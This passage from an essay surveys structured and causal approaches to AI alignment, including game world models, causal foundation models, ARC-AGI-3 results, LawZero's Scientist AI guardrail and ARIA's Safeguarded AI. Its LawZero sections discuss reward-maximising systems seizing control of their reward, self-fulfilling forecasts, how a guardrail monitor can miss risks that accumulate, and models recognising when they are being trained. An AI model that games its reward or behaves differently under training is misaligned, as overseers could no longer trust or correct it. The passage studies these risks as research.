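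p(next | history) ∝ Π_i p_i(next | history)^θ_i

One expert might predict that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player two pixels to the left, and another that touching a skull kills the player. If an expert doesn't cover something, it gives every outcome equal probability, so it doesn't affect the result. A language model writes the experts from short stretches of play. Ordinary training then finds the weights θ_i, and the system discards experts with very low weights.

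Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on a variant of each that rearranged familiar objects. PoE-World and WorldCoder were given a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and then played at most 3,000 steps. PPO, a standard deep-learning method, was trained on much more play. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's when one side reaches 21.

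| Method | Pong | Pong with three balls and three opponents | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO after 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 |
| PPO after 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 |

PoE-World did best when data were scarce. It also did nearly as well on the new version of Pong as on the original without needing a new demonstration, which is the kind of generalisation that structure should provide. Piriyakulkij and colleagues contrast this with Diamond, a neural world model that still sometimes predicted that players could walk through walls after training on almost 100 hours of play.

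But PoE-World still lost Pong heavily, and PPO overtook it after somewhat more than a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player gets 100 points for collecting the first key of a long game, and PPO is a weak opponent there. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that a neural-network system beat a standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark, including Montezuma's Revenge, although it needed billions of frames. So structure saved a great deal of data in these games, but the networks reached higher scores when plenty of play was available.

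Object detection may be the biggest obstacle to larger tests. PoE-World needs a list of the objects on the screen, and the available detector was so unreliable that the researchers had to correct it by hand for each game. They write that this made it infeasible to test the full set of Atari games. A system that models people would have a harder version of this problem, because nobody has a detector for beliefs and values.

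Programs do have a safety advantage, because people can inspect them. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) emphasises that anyone can replay and check such a model without the network that wrote it. This would suit imitative generalisation, where people have to judge how plausible an explanation is. However, PoE-World's programs can exceed 4,000 lines for a single game, and people would probably need a lot of help to judge a program that models a city or an economy.

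### Networks that infer causal effects

A network can also infer structure directly from data if it has practised on enough examples. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, review networks that estimate the effects of interventions in this way. Training repeats four steps:

1. A computer generates a random causal system.
2. It produces a table of ordinary observations from that system.
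3. It simulates an intervention and records the true effect.
4. The network tries to predict that effect from the observations alone.

After enough repetitions, the network can estimate an effect from a new table of real data in one pass, without further training. Real data can't easily replace the artificial systems, because nobody observes both what happened to a patient who took a drug and what would have happened to the same patient without it.

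Stith and colleagues compared three such networks with conventional statistical methods on a benchmark derived from a study of job training. The people in the data are real, but the outcomes are simulated so that the true effects are known. The best network, CausalPFN, had an error of 8.97 in estimating individual effects in the larger dataset, compared with 9.04 for the best conventional method. In the smaller dataset, the figures were 14.00 and 13.65. The network took 18 seconds and the conventional method about 1,800.

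The hundredfold difference in speed partly reflects a choice in the experiment. The researchers allowed 900 seconds to tune each component of a conventional method, and the best conventional method has two. It isn't clear how much accuracy that method would have lost with less tuning time. The networks' times also leave out their original training. Cresswell also co-wrote CausalPFN, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

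The other two networks, Do-PFN and CausalFM, did much worse. Their estimates of the average effect had relative errors between 0.88 and 0.95, while answering "no effect" would give an error of 1. All three networks had trained on artificial causal systems, but their designers chose differently which systems to generate and what the network should predict. These systems serve as the network's prior, and Stith and colleagues write that nobody has yet published research on the quality of such priors.

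More training won't remove the identifiability problem either. The CausalPFN paper proves that the model's estimate approaches the truth with more data only if the effect is identifiable among the systems in its prior. The benchmark met this condition because every variable that influenced both the training and the outcome was in the table.

In *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026) trained one network, TabPFN-CFM, to predict both the causal graph and the effects of interventions. On artificial systems with a kind of curve it hadn't trained on, the network scored 0.89 for finding the graph's arrows, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best of the other methods scored 0.69. The network's squared error in predicting interventions was 0.77, compared with 0.89 for the best conventional method.

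Zhu and colleagues also gave the network the true graph. Its error on interventions fell only from 0.765 to 0.739. The graph made no difference to ordinary predictions, as theory implies. On two datasets based on real sales and law-school admissions, the graph sometimes made predictions slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. So this network either inferred most of what it needed without the graph or didn't make full use of the graph when given it.

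Other researchers build the structure into the network's design. In *Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction*, Xu, Mameche and Vreeken (2026) describe TabOrder, which infers an order for the variables and predicts each one only from those before it. They tested it on a chain in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. The ordinary network TabPFN predicted Y accurately from X and Z, but failed when they changed how Y produces Z. TabOrder remained accurate because it had learned to predict Y without Z.

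This is the same trade-off as in the skin cancer example, since ignoring Z discards useful information whenever the link to Z is stable. TabOrder's method of finding the order also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the mechanisms have a particular form. But TabOrder does show that a transformer can work with a causal constraint, so a structured learner doesn't have to give up the tools that made large networks successful.

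### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

A network that infers structure can itself perform worse under distribution shift. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning*, examined networks that train on artificial datasets paired with their true causal graphs, then predict the graph behind a new dataset. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, AVICI, a leading network of this kind, scored 97.8 on artificial data similar to its training data. It scored 62.3 on real measurements of 11 proteins, below the 67.1 scored by the much older PC algorithm.

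They then tested whether a network can recombine what it has learned. They varied the form of the mechanisms, the type of graph and the distribution of the noise. One version of the network trained on the exact combination used in the test, while another trained on all the same elements but never in that combination. The task was only to find which variables are directly linked, not the direction of the links.

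| Test data | Trained on this combination | Trained on the ingredients in other combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth random curves, evenly random graph | 82.1 | 64.4 |
| Smooth random curves, graph with hubs | 100.0 | 74.4 |
| Straight lines, evenly random graph | 81.4 | 66.7 |
| Straight lines, graph with hubs | 100.0 | 82.7 |
| Polynomial curves, evenly random graph | 94.3 | 85.6 |
| Polynomial curves, graph with hubs | 100.0 | 91.2 |

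The score fell in all six cases. Deng and colleagues conclude that the networks memorise particular configurations instead of learning how the parts work separately. The comparison may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the first version had 2,000 training datasets of exactly the right kind, while the second divided its 2,000 among six combinations. A larger and more varied training set might reduce the gap, but AVICI had trained on a wide variety of systems and still did badly on the proteins.

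This is a problem for the hybrid route, because a network that can't recombine familiar parts may select the wrong causal graph in new conditions, even though the correct graph would generalise.

Deng and colleagues' remedy is to train a new network for each dataset. Their method starts from a rough graph, makes 2,000 small random changes to it and collects 200 of the resulting graphs. It then generates artificial data from each graph and trains the network on that data. This raised the score on the protein data to 78.9. When the search started from a random graph instead, the score was 58.6, though it rose to 71.9 with 5,000 changes.

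The improvement brings back the long computation that amortised inference was meant to avoid. On a high-end graphics processor, the method took about half an hour for 10 variables and two hours for 30. Deng and colleagues reasonably argue that a biologist studying proteins can wait for hours or even weeks, but an AI system that has to act on new situations as they arise usually can't wait that long.

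### Working out unfamiliar rules

General-purpose models have recently become much better at ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that seemed to favour structured learners. It consists of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

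When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best general-purpose model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 30.16%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, the newest of these models, using different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the games. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and is used for the foundation's comparisons. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which includes OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

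The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% took six months. The further 37 points came from a change of software on the same day, so they aren't evidence of progress over time. They do show that a score depends on the harness as well as the model, and that managing past observations well can matter a great deal when a player is inferring rules.

These results weaken the argument that a learner needs built-in structure to learn a new environment quickly. GPT-6 Astra has no special component for objects or collisions like those in EMPA and AXIOM. But it had an enormous amount of earlier training, whereas AXIOM starts with a few assumptions and at most 1.6 million parameters, so a structured learner may still need fewer resources to learn a simple game. Nobody can settle this from the published scores, because EMPA, AXIOM and PoE-World played different games.

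A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a model learned the correct structure. The benchmark records actions, and a player can often win with an incomplete or wrong idea of the rules. If red tiles are deadly and blue ones are harmless, a player who believes that all coloured tiles are deadly will do just as well on any level with a path that avoids coloured tiles. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to agents that can handle every goal up to a certain depth, and each of these games sets only a few goals.

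A better test would be to change one rule after the player had learned a game and check whether it adjusted only the predictions that depend on that rule. Testers could also ask it to predict the results of actions that don't help it win. Vafa and colleagues did something similar with planetary orbits, testing predictions of the forces as well as the positions. If the player wrote out the rules, as it understood them, as a program, people could compare that program with the game's real code, but they would also have to check that the player used the program to choose its actions.

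Games also let a player correct itself, because a player who misunderstands the rules will eventually make a move that fails and can then try another explanation. Learning this way is valuable in science and engineering, where experiments can expose mistakes, but it helps much less with human values, where people may approve of a wrong answer.

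## Who pursues the approach and why they are few

Pursuing the whole proposal means looking for the true structure behind the data, using that structure to make AI safe, planning to match the leading systems and testing the method at scale. As of late 2026, none of the groups closest to the proposal does all four. The closest is LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. It is developing a system called Scientist AI, which would predict and explain events without having goals of its own.

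### How Scientist AI would answer a question

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues set out the idea at length and argue that training a capable system to maximise reward gives it a reason to take control of whatever supplies the reward. They compare such a system to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish but can take the fish once it is fully grown.

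Their alternative combined a world model that proposes theories to explain the data with a separate system that uses those theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which the two parts are the *Explainer* and the *Predictor*.

The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement y is true, given another statement x and the training data. It is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which weights every explanation of the data by its prior probability and by how well it fits. This makes Scientist AI a version of the structural approach. In the husky example, an ordinary network learns one way of labelling the dogs. An ideal posterior would keep both explanations. Unless the prior strongly favoured one of them, the label for a husky on grass would be uncertain, and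 that uncertainty could show that the training data had not settled the question.

The Predictor can answer directly, or it can use statements z that the Explainer proposes:

Q(y | x) ≈ Σ_z Q(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

Suppose the question is whether a bridge will be closed tomorrow, and the Explainer proposes that engineers have found a crack. If the Predictor assigns a 20% probability to a crack, 90% to closure with a crack and 5% to closure without one, the implied probability of closure is 22%. If its direct answer is 40%, training penalises the inconsistency. Averaging over 50 proposed statements takes about 100 evaluations, while answering directly takes one.

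Ordinary language models are often inconsistent in this way. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work in which their probabilities broke simple rules, such as the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A. It examines whether the newest models are already consistent when they have to infer the hidden statement from evidence. If they are, this part of LawZero's training will add less. Consistency also doesn't guarantee truth, because false beliefs can be consistent with each other.

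### Separating facts from claims

Most text records what somebody said, which may be false. LawZero therefore plans to rewrite its training data before training the Predictor on it, a step it calls *contextualisation*. "The bridge is closed" would become "this newspaper reported on Tuesday that the bridge is closed". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would enter the data as plain facts. Whenever somebody claims X, the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations of the claim.

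The Predictor would then have to learn an error model to explain why people say false things. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the bridge is closed, and a newspaper reports a closure 90% of the time when the bridge is closed and 1% of the time when it is open. One report raises the probability of closure to 48%, and three independent reports raise it to 99.99%. But if two of the newspapers copied the third, the probability is still 48%, and a learner that didn't account for the copying would wrongly put it at 99.99%. Mistakes that nearly everybody makes cause the same problem, because the people repeating them aren't independent sources.

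Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually be the preferred explanations because one fact can account for many separate claims, though they say this premise still needs testing. The assumption is plausible for questions about bridges but less so for human values, where Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to distinguish what people want from its opposite.

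LawZero avoids part of that problem. It treats "torture is wrong" as something people say, and Bengio and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees the system will converge on moral truth. Scientist AI also doesn't need a complete account of what people value, because people would name a harm they want to avoid and the Predictor would estimate its probability. The Predictor would still have to understand the harm as people intend it, including in cases where they would fail to notice it.

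The diamond example is such a case. The Predictor's statement "the diamond is safe" might come to mean that people would believe it is safe. Bengio and colleagues expect consistency training and plain-language explanations to make this less likely, but acknowledge that beliefs the network can't put into words would stay hidden. Christiano had considered consistency checks for the same purpose, but told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that they were "still not good enough" and that he was looking at ways to check *why* a model's answers were consistent.

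### The guardrail

LawZero intends to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail that checks proposed answers and the actions of other AI systems. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a harm H by at least a threshold α. The log-odds of H are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of H.

An answer that raises the risk of a disaster from one in a million to one in 100,000 increases the log-odds by 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would block it. It would allow one that raises a risk from 50% to 60%, which increases the log-odds by only 0.4. The measure therefore limits increases in the risk of rare disasters more tightly than increases in the risk of harms that are already likely.

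Small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each add 0.05 to the log-odds of disaster, the guardrail will release them all, although together they multiply the odds by about 148. Bengio and colleagues require a separate check on the whole series, but leave that check to future work. They also assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be wrong in an emergency ward.

### Why LawZero expects the Predictor to be safe

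A guardrail is useless if the Predictor itself has harmful goals. LawZero's main protection against this is *consequence invariance*, the requirement that training never reward a version of the Predictor for what happens after people use it.

Suppose a well-known system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a 90% chance of failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it publishes 2%, the bank survives. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to publish self-fulfilling ones. Under LawZero's rules, the outcome can't affect the current training run, although it may enter the data for a later one. When several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, separate code that people can inspect chooses among them, for example by preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm.

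This condition forbids choosing between versions of the Predictor by how well they did in use, even though that is a normal way to develop a product.

The paper's central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway. It groups Predictors into bands with similar training error and states that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is only a few lines long, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small.

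Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

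But errors often have a common cause. A network that has learned to recognise huskies by the snow around them will mislabel every husky on grass, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so. If one Predictor in 100 had a similar misconception about psychological harm, the share making all 10,000 errors could be near 1%. The theorem allows for this, since such Predictors would count towards R or C, but nobody has measured either number, and Bengio and colleagues write that neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

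The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates. If the data and the prior support a wrong model of people, the posterior will be wrong too, and the theorem does not protect against that error. It therefore addresses whether training would produce a system with harmful aims of its own, but not whether the system would learn the correct structure. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, which are at least as important as the chance itself.

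### What LawZero has so far

Much of Scientist AI is still a specification. The safety paper gives requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm, and it leaves tests of the main assumptions to future work. LawZero's research page describes no test of the complete system.

The page describes one set of experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked the model to identify that sentence. All the models could do this, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembles a technique that developers use in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could recognise from such disturbances that it was being trained. That would matter for any safety method that relies on a model behaving the same way in training and in use, but the experiments aren't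 evidence that Scientist AI works.

LawZero began with 15 employees and $30 million in funding, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). It had about 30 employees in 2026. After a grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025, LawZero had raised more than US$35 million in total, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA.

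Much larger funding followed on 16 September 2026, when LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a favourable article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

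LawZero intends to match the leading systems eventually. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said at the launch he wanted to prove the method first, starting from open-source models, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. He considers this essential because a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

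### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, described the idea behind it with Bengio and others in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The approach combines a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what must not happen there, and a verifier that uses the model to check whether an AI system's plan satisfies the specification.

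For example, engineers might use AI to help write a model of an electricity grid. An AI system would then design a controller for the grid and prove that it keeps the risk of a blackout below a certain level. Simple software can check the proof even if no person could have found it, so nobody has to trust the system that designed the controller. The guarantee is only as reliable as the model, so the programme needs the right structure. But people can inspect an explicit model, and it has to cover only one domain.

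ARIA originally planned to develop specialised machine-learning systems for this work. Since late 2025 it appears to have put more emphasis on the mathematical tools, as general-purpose AI systems became better at writing models and proofs. If that continues, Safeguarded AI will depend on the leading systems and won't need to compete with them.

Its specifications are a harder problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold. Bengio and colleagues argue there that nobody can write a complete list of unacceptable outcomes, which is a difficulty for any method that certifies a system against a formal specification. They would instead block an action if it was too likely to violate any plausible interpretation of the specification. Suppose an action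 has a 0.1% risk of harm under the usual meaning of "harm" and a 30% risk under a less common one. With a limit of 1%, their guardrail would block the action even if it assigned the second meaning a probability of only 1%, provided that still counted as plausible. It would do so although the average risk, weighted by the probability of each meaning, would be only about 0.4%. The guardrail will therefore also block many harmless actions.

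### Concepts that different models share

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two independent alignment researchers, study when two systems with different internal models must share a concept. Their answer in *Natural Latents* (2025), for data in two parts, X₁ and X₂, is a latent variable that meets two conditions.

- *Mediation*: once somebody knows the latent variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
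- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose someone tosses a coin with an unknown bias 2,000 times and divides the tosses into two halves. Once they know the bias, the first half doesn't help them predict the second. Either half is also enough to estimate the bias to within about 1.6 percentage points. The bias therefore approximately meets both conditions.

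Suppose another system makes the same predictions using a different latent variable, M, which satisfies mediation. If the conditions hold exactly, M must determine the first system's concept. This is because the two parts of the data are independent given M, yet each part determines the concept. If the concept could still vary once M was fixed, the two parts would vary together and so would not be independent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an approximate version of this result holds when the conditions are only nearly true.

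The theory of natural latents answers part of the identifiability problem, because it picks out hidden variables that any suitable model has to contain. People's values may not be among them. A natural latent must be redundant, meaning that separate parts of the data each determine it, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even all of a person's behaviour together doesn't determine what they want. What a person tends to do meets this condition much more easily. The theory also describes models without providing a way to train one.

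### Probabilistic programs and causal representations

A *probabilistic program* makes some random choices, so that people can run it forwards to simulate events or reason backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. Tan, Mann and colleagues' system for inferring goals from failed plans is one example. Groups that build such programs look for structure, and some of them aim at alignment. Tan's co-authors on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* include Skalse and Abate, who studied wrong error models, and Joshua Tenenbaum, who helped develop the game-playing system EMPA. But these groups' programs have mostly handled games and small laboratory tasks, usually with a vocabulary that people supplied.

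Academic causal representation learning has the most direct claim to be seeking the true structure, since it proves theorems about when a learner can recover the real variables. The field rarely aims at alignment, however, and its methods have struggled outside simulations. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), Gamella, Bing and Runge tested several methods on an optical device they built to satisfy the methods' core assumptions. None recovered the known factors, and most also failed on a simpler, simulated version of the device.

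| Group | Seeks the true structure | Aims at alignment | Plans to match leading systems | Tried at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Yes, as explanations in ordinary language | Yes | Yes, after proving the method | No published test |
| Safeguarded AI | Yes, one domain at a time | Yes | No, it would use them | Not as a general system |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Yes, for concepts that models share | Yes | No | No |
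| Probabilistic programming | Yes, within a chosen vocabulary | Sometimes | Rarely | Mostly games and small tasks |
| Causal representation learning | Yes | Rarely | No | Mostly simulations |

### Why so few groups attempt all of it

The organisations with enough computing power have little reason to try. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledged in an interview with Fortune that most leading laboratories still pursue autonomous agents because of the prospect of quick profits and lower costs. A system that can do an employee's work is easier to sell than one that gives the probability that somebody else's plan is harmful. A laboratory that tried the approach would also have to accept consequence invariance, which means giving up training methods that make its products better at completing tasks.

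Researchers in causality, by contrast, are expected to prove that their methods find the right structure, and such proofs need assumptions that are easiest to guarantee in a small or artificial system. For example, Richens and Everitt used tiny simulated environments, and Gamella, Bing and Runge had to build a device to get real data with a known answer. Nobody can get such data for human values, so a researcher who moved from optics to values could no longer meet the standard by which the field judges success.

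Alignment researchers, who do care about values, have other options. Christiano told Filan in 2021 that he was particularly interested in interpretability, the study of what a trained network has learned, and in using AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. Both methods start from the networks that laboratories are already building, so neither has to compete with them. His research at the time aimed to keep a network's knowledge of the world while discarding any unwanted goal. If the network used unfamiliar concepts, this could require a direct translator, but nobody would have to build a separate model of the world.

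Researchers can also test these methods sooner. Christiano suggested having people who lack expertise in a subject train a model, then asking experts to judge the result. A structural model of human values has no similar intermediate test that everyone would accept.

### What critics and supporters have said

Christiano gave one of the clearest negative judgements in 2021, when he told Filan that "the game seems pretty rough" because he doubted the available error models. He was judging inverse reinforcement learning, before LawZero existed, but Scientist AI also depends on assumptions about why people say what they say.

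The writer Gwern Branwen made an economic objection to systems without goals in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argues that agents will be more useful than systems that only give advice, and also more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to perform. Bengio and colleagues answer by supplying that kind of search separately, through the Explainer and through code that people can inspect, with the Predictor checking the results. Only a large experiment can settle whether such a system could keep up with an agent trained as a whole.

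Andrew Dickson criticises plans like ARIA's in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof applies to a model, and that nobody can model people or biology accurately enough for the proof to guarantee much about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that its guarantees depend on the model, but argues that a model can include its own uncertainty and that even a partial guarantee would be better than relying on tests alone. This argument is more convincing for an electricity grid than for a system that advises a government.

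"Long shot" summarises these critics' reasons, together with Sutton's argument that built-in knowledge loses to computing power, though none of the critics uses the phrase for this approach.

Bengio has become more hopeful. He told Fortune that three years earlier he had been desperate and could see no way to avoid the catastrophic risks. By January 2026 he was convinced that people could build AI systems without hidden goals, and increasingly confident that they could do it within a reasonable time. He attributed the change to a new line of work rather than a single discovery. He added that even a safe method would need good governance, since the wrong people could misuse it.
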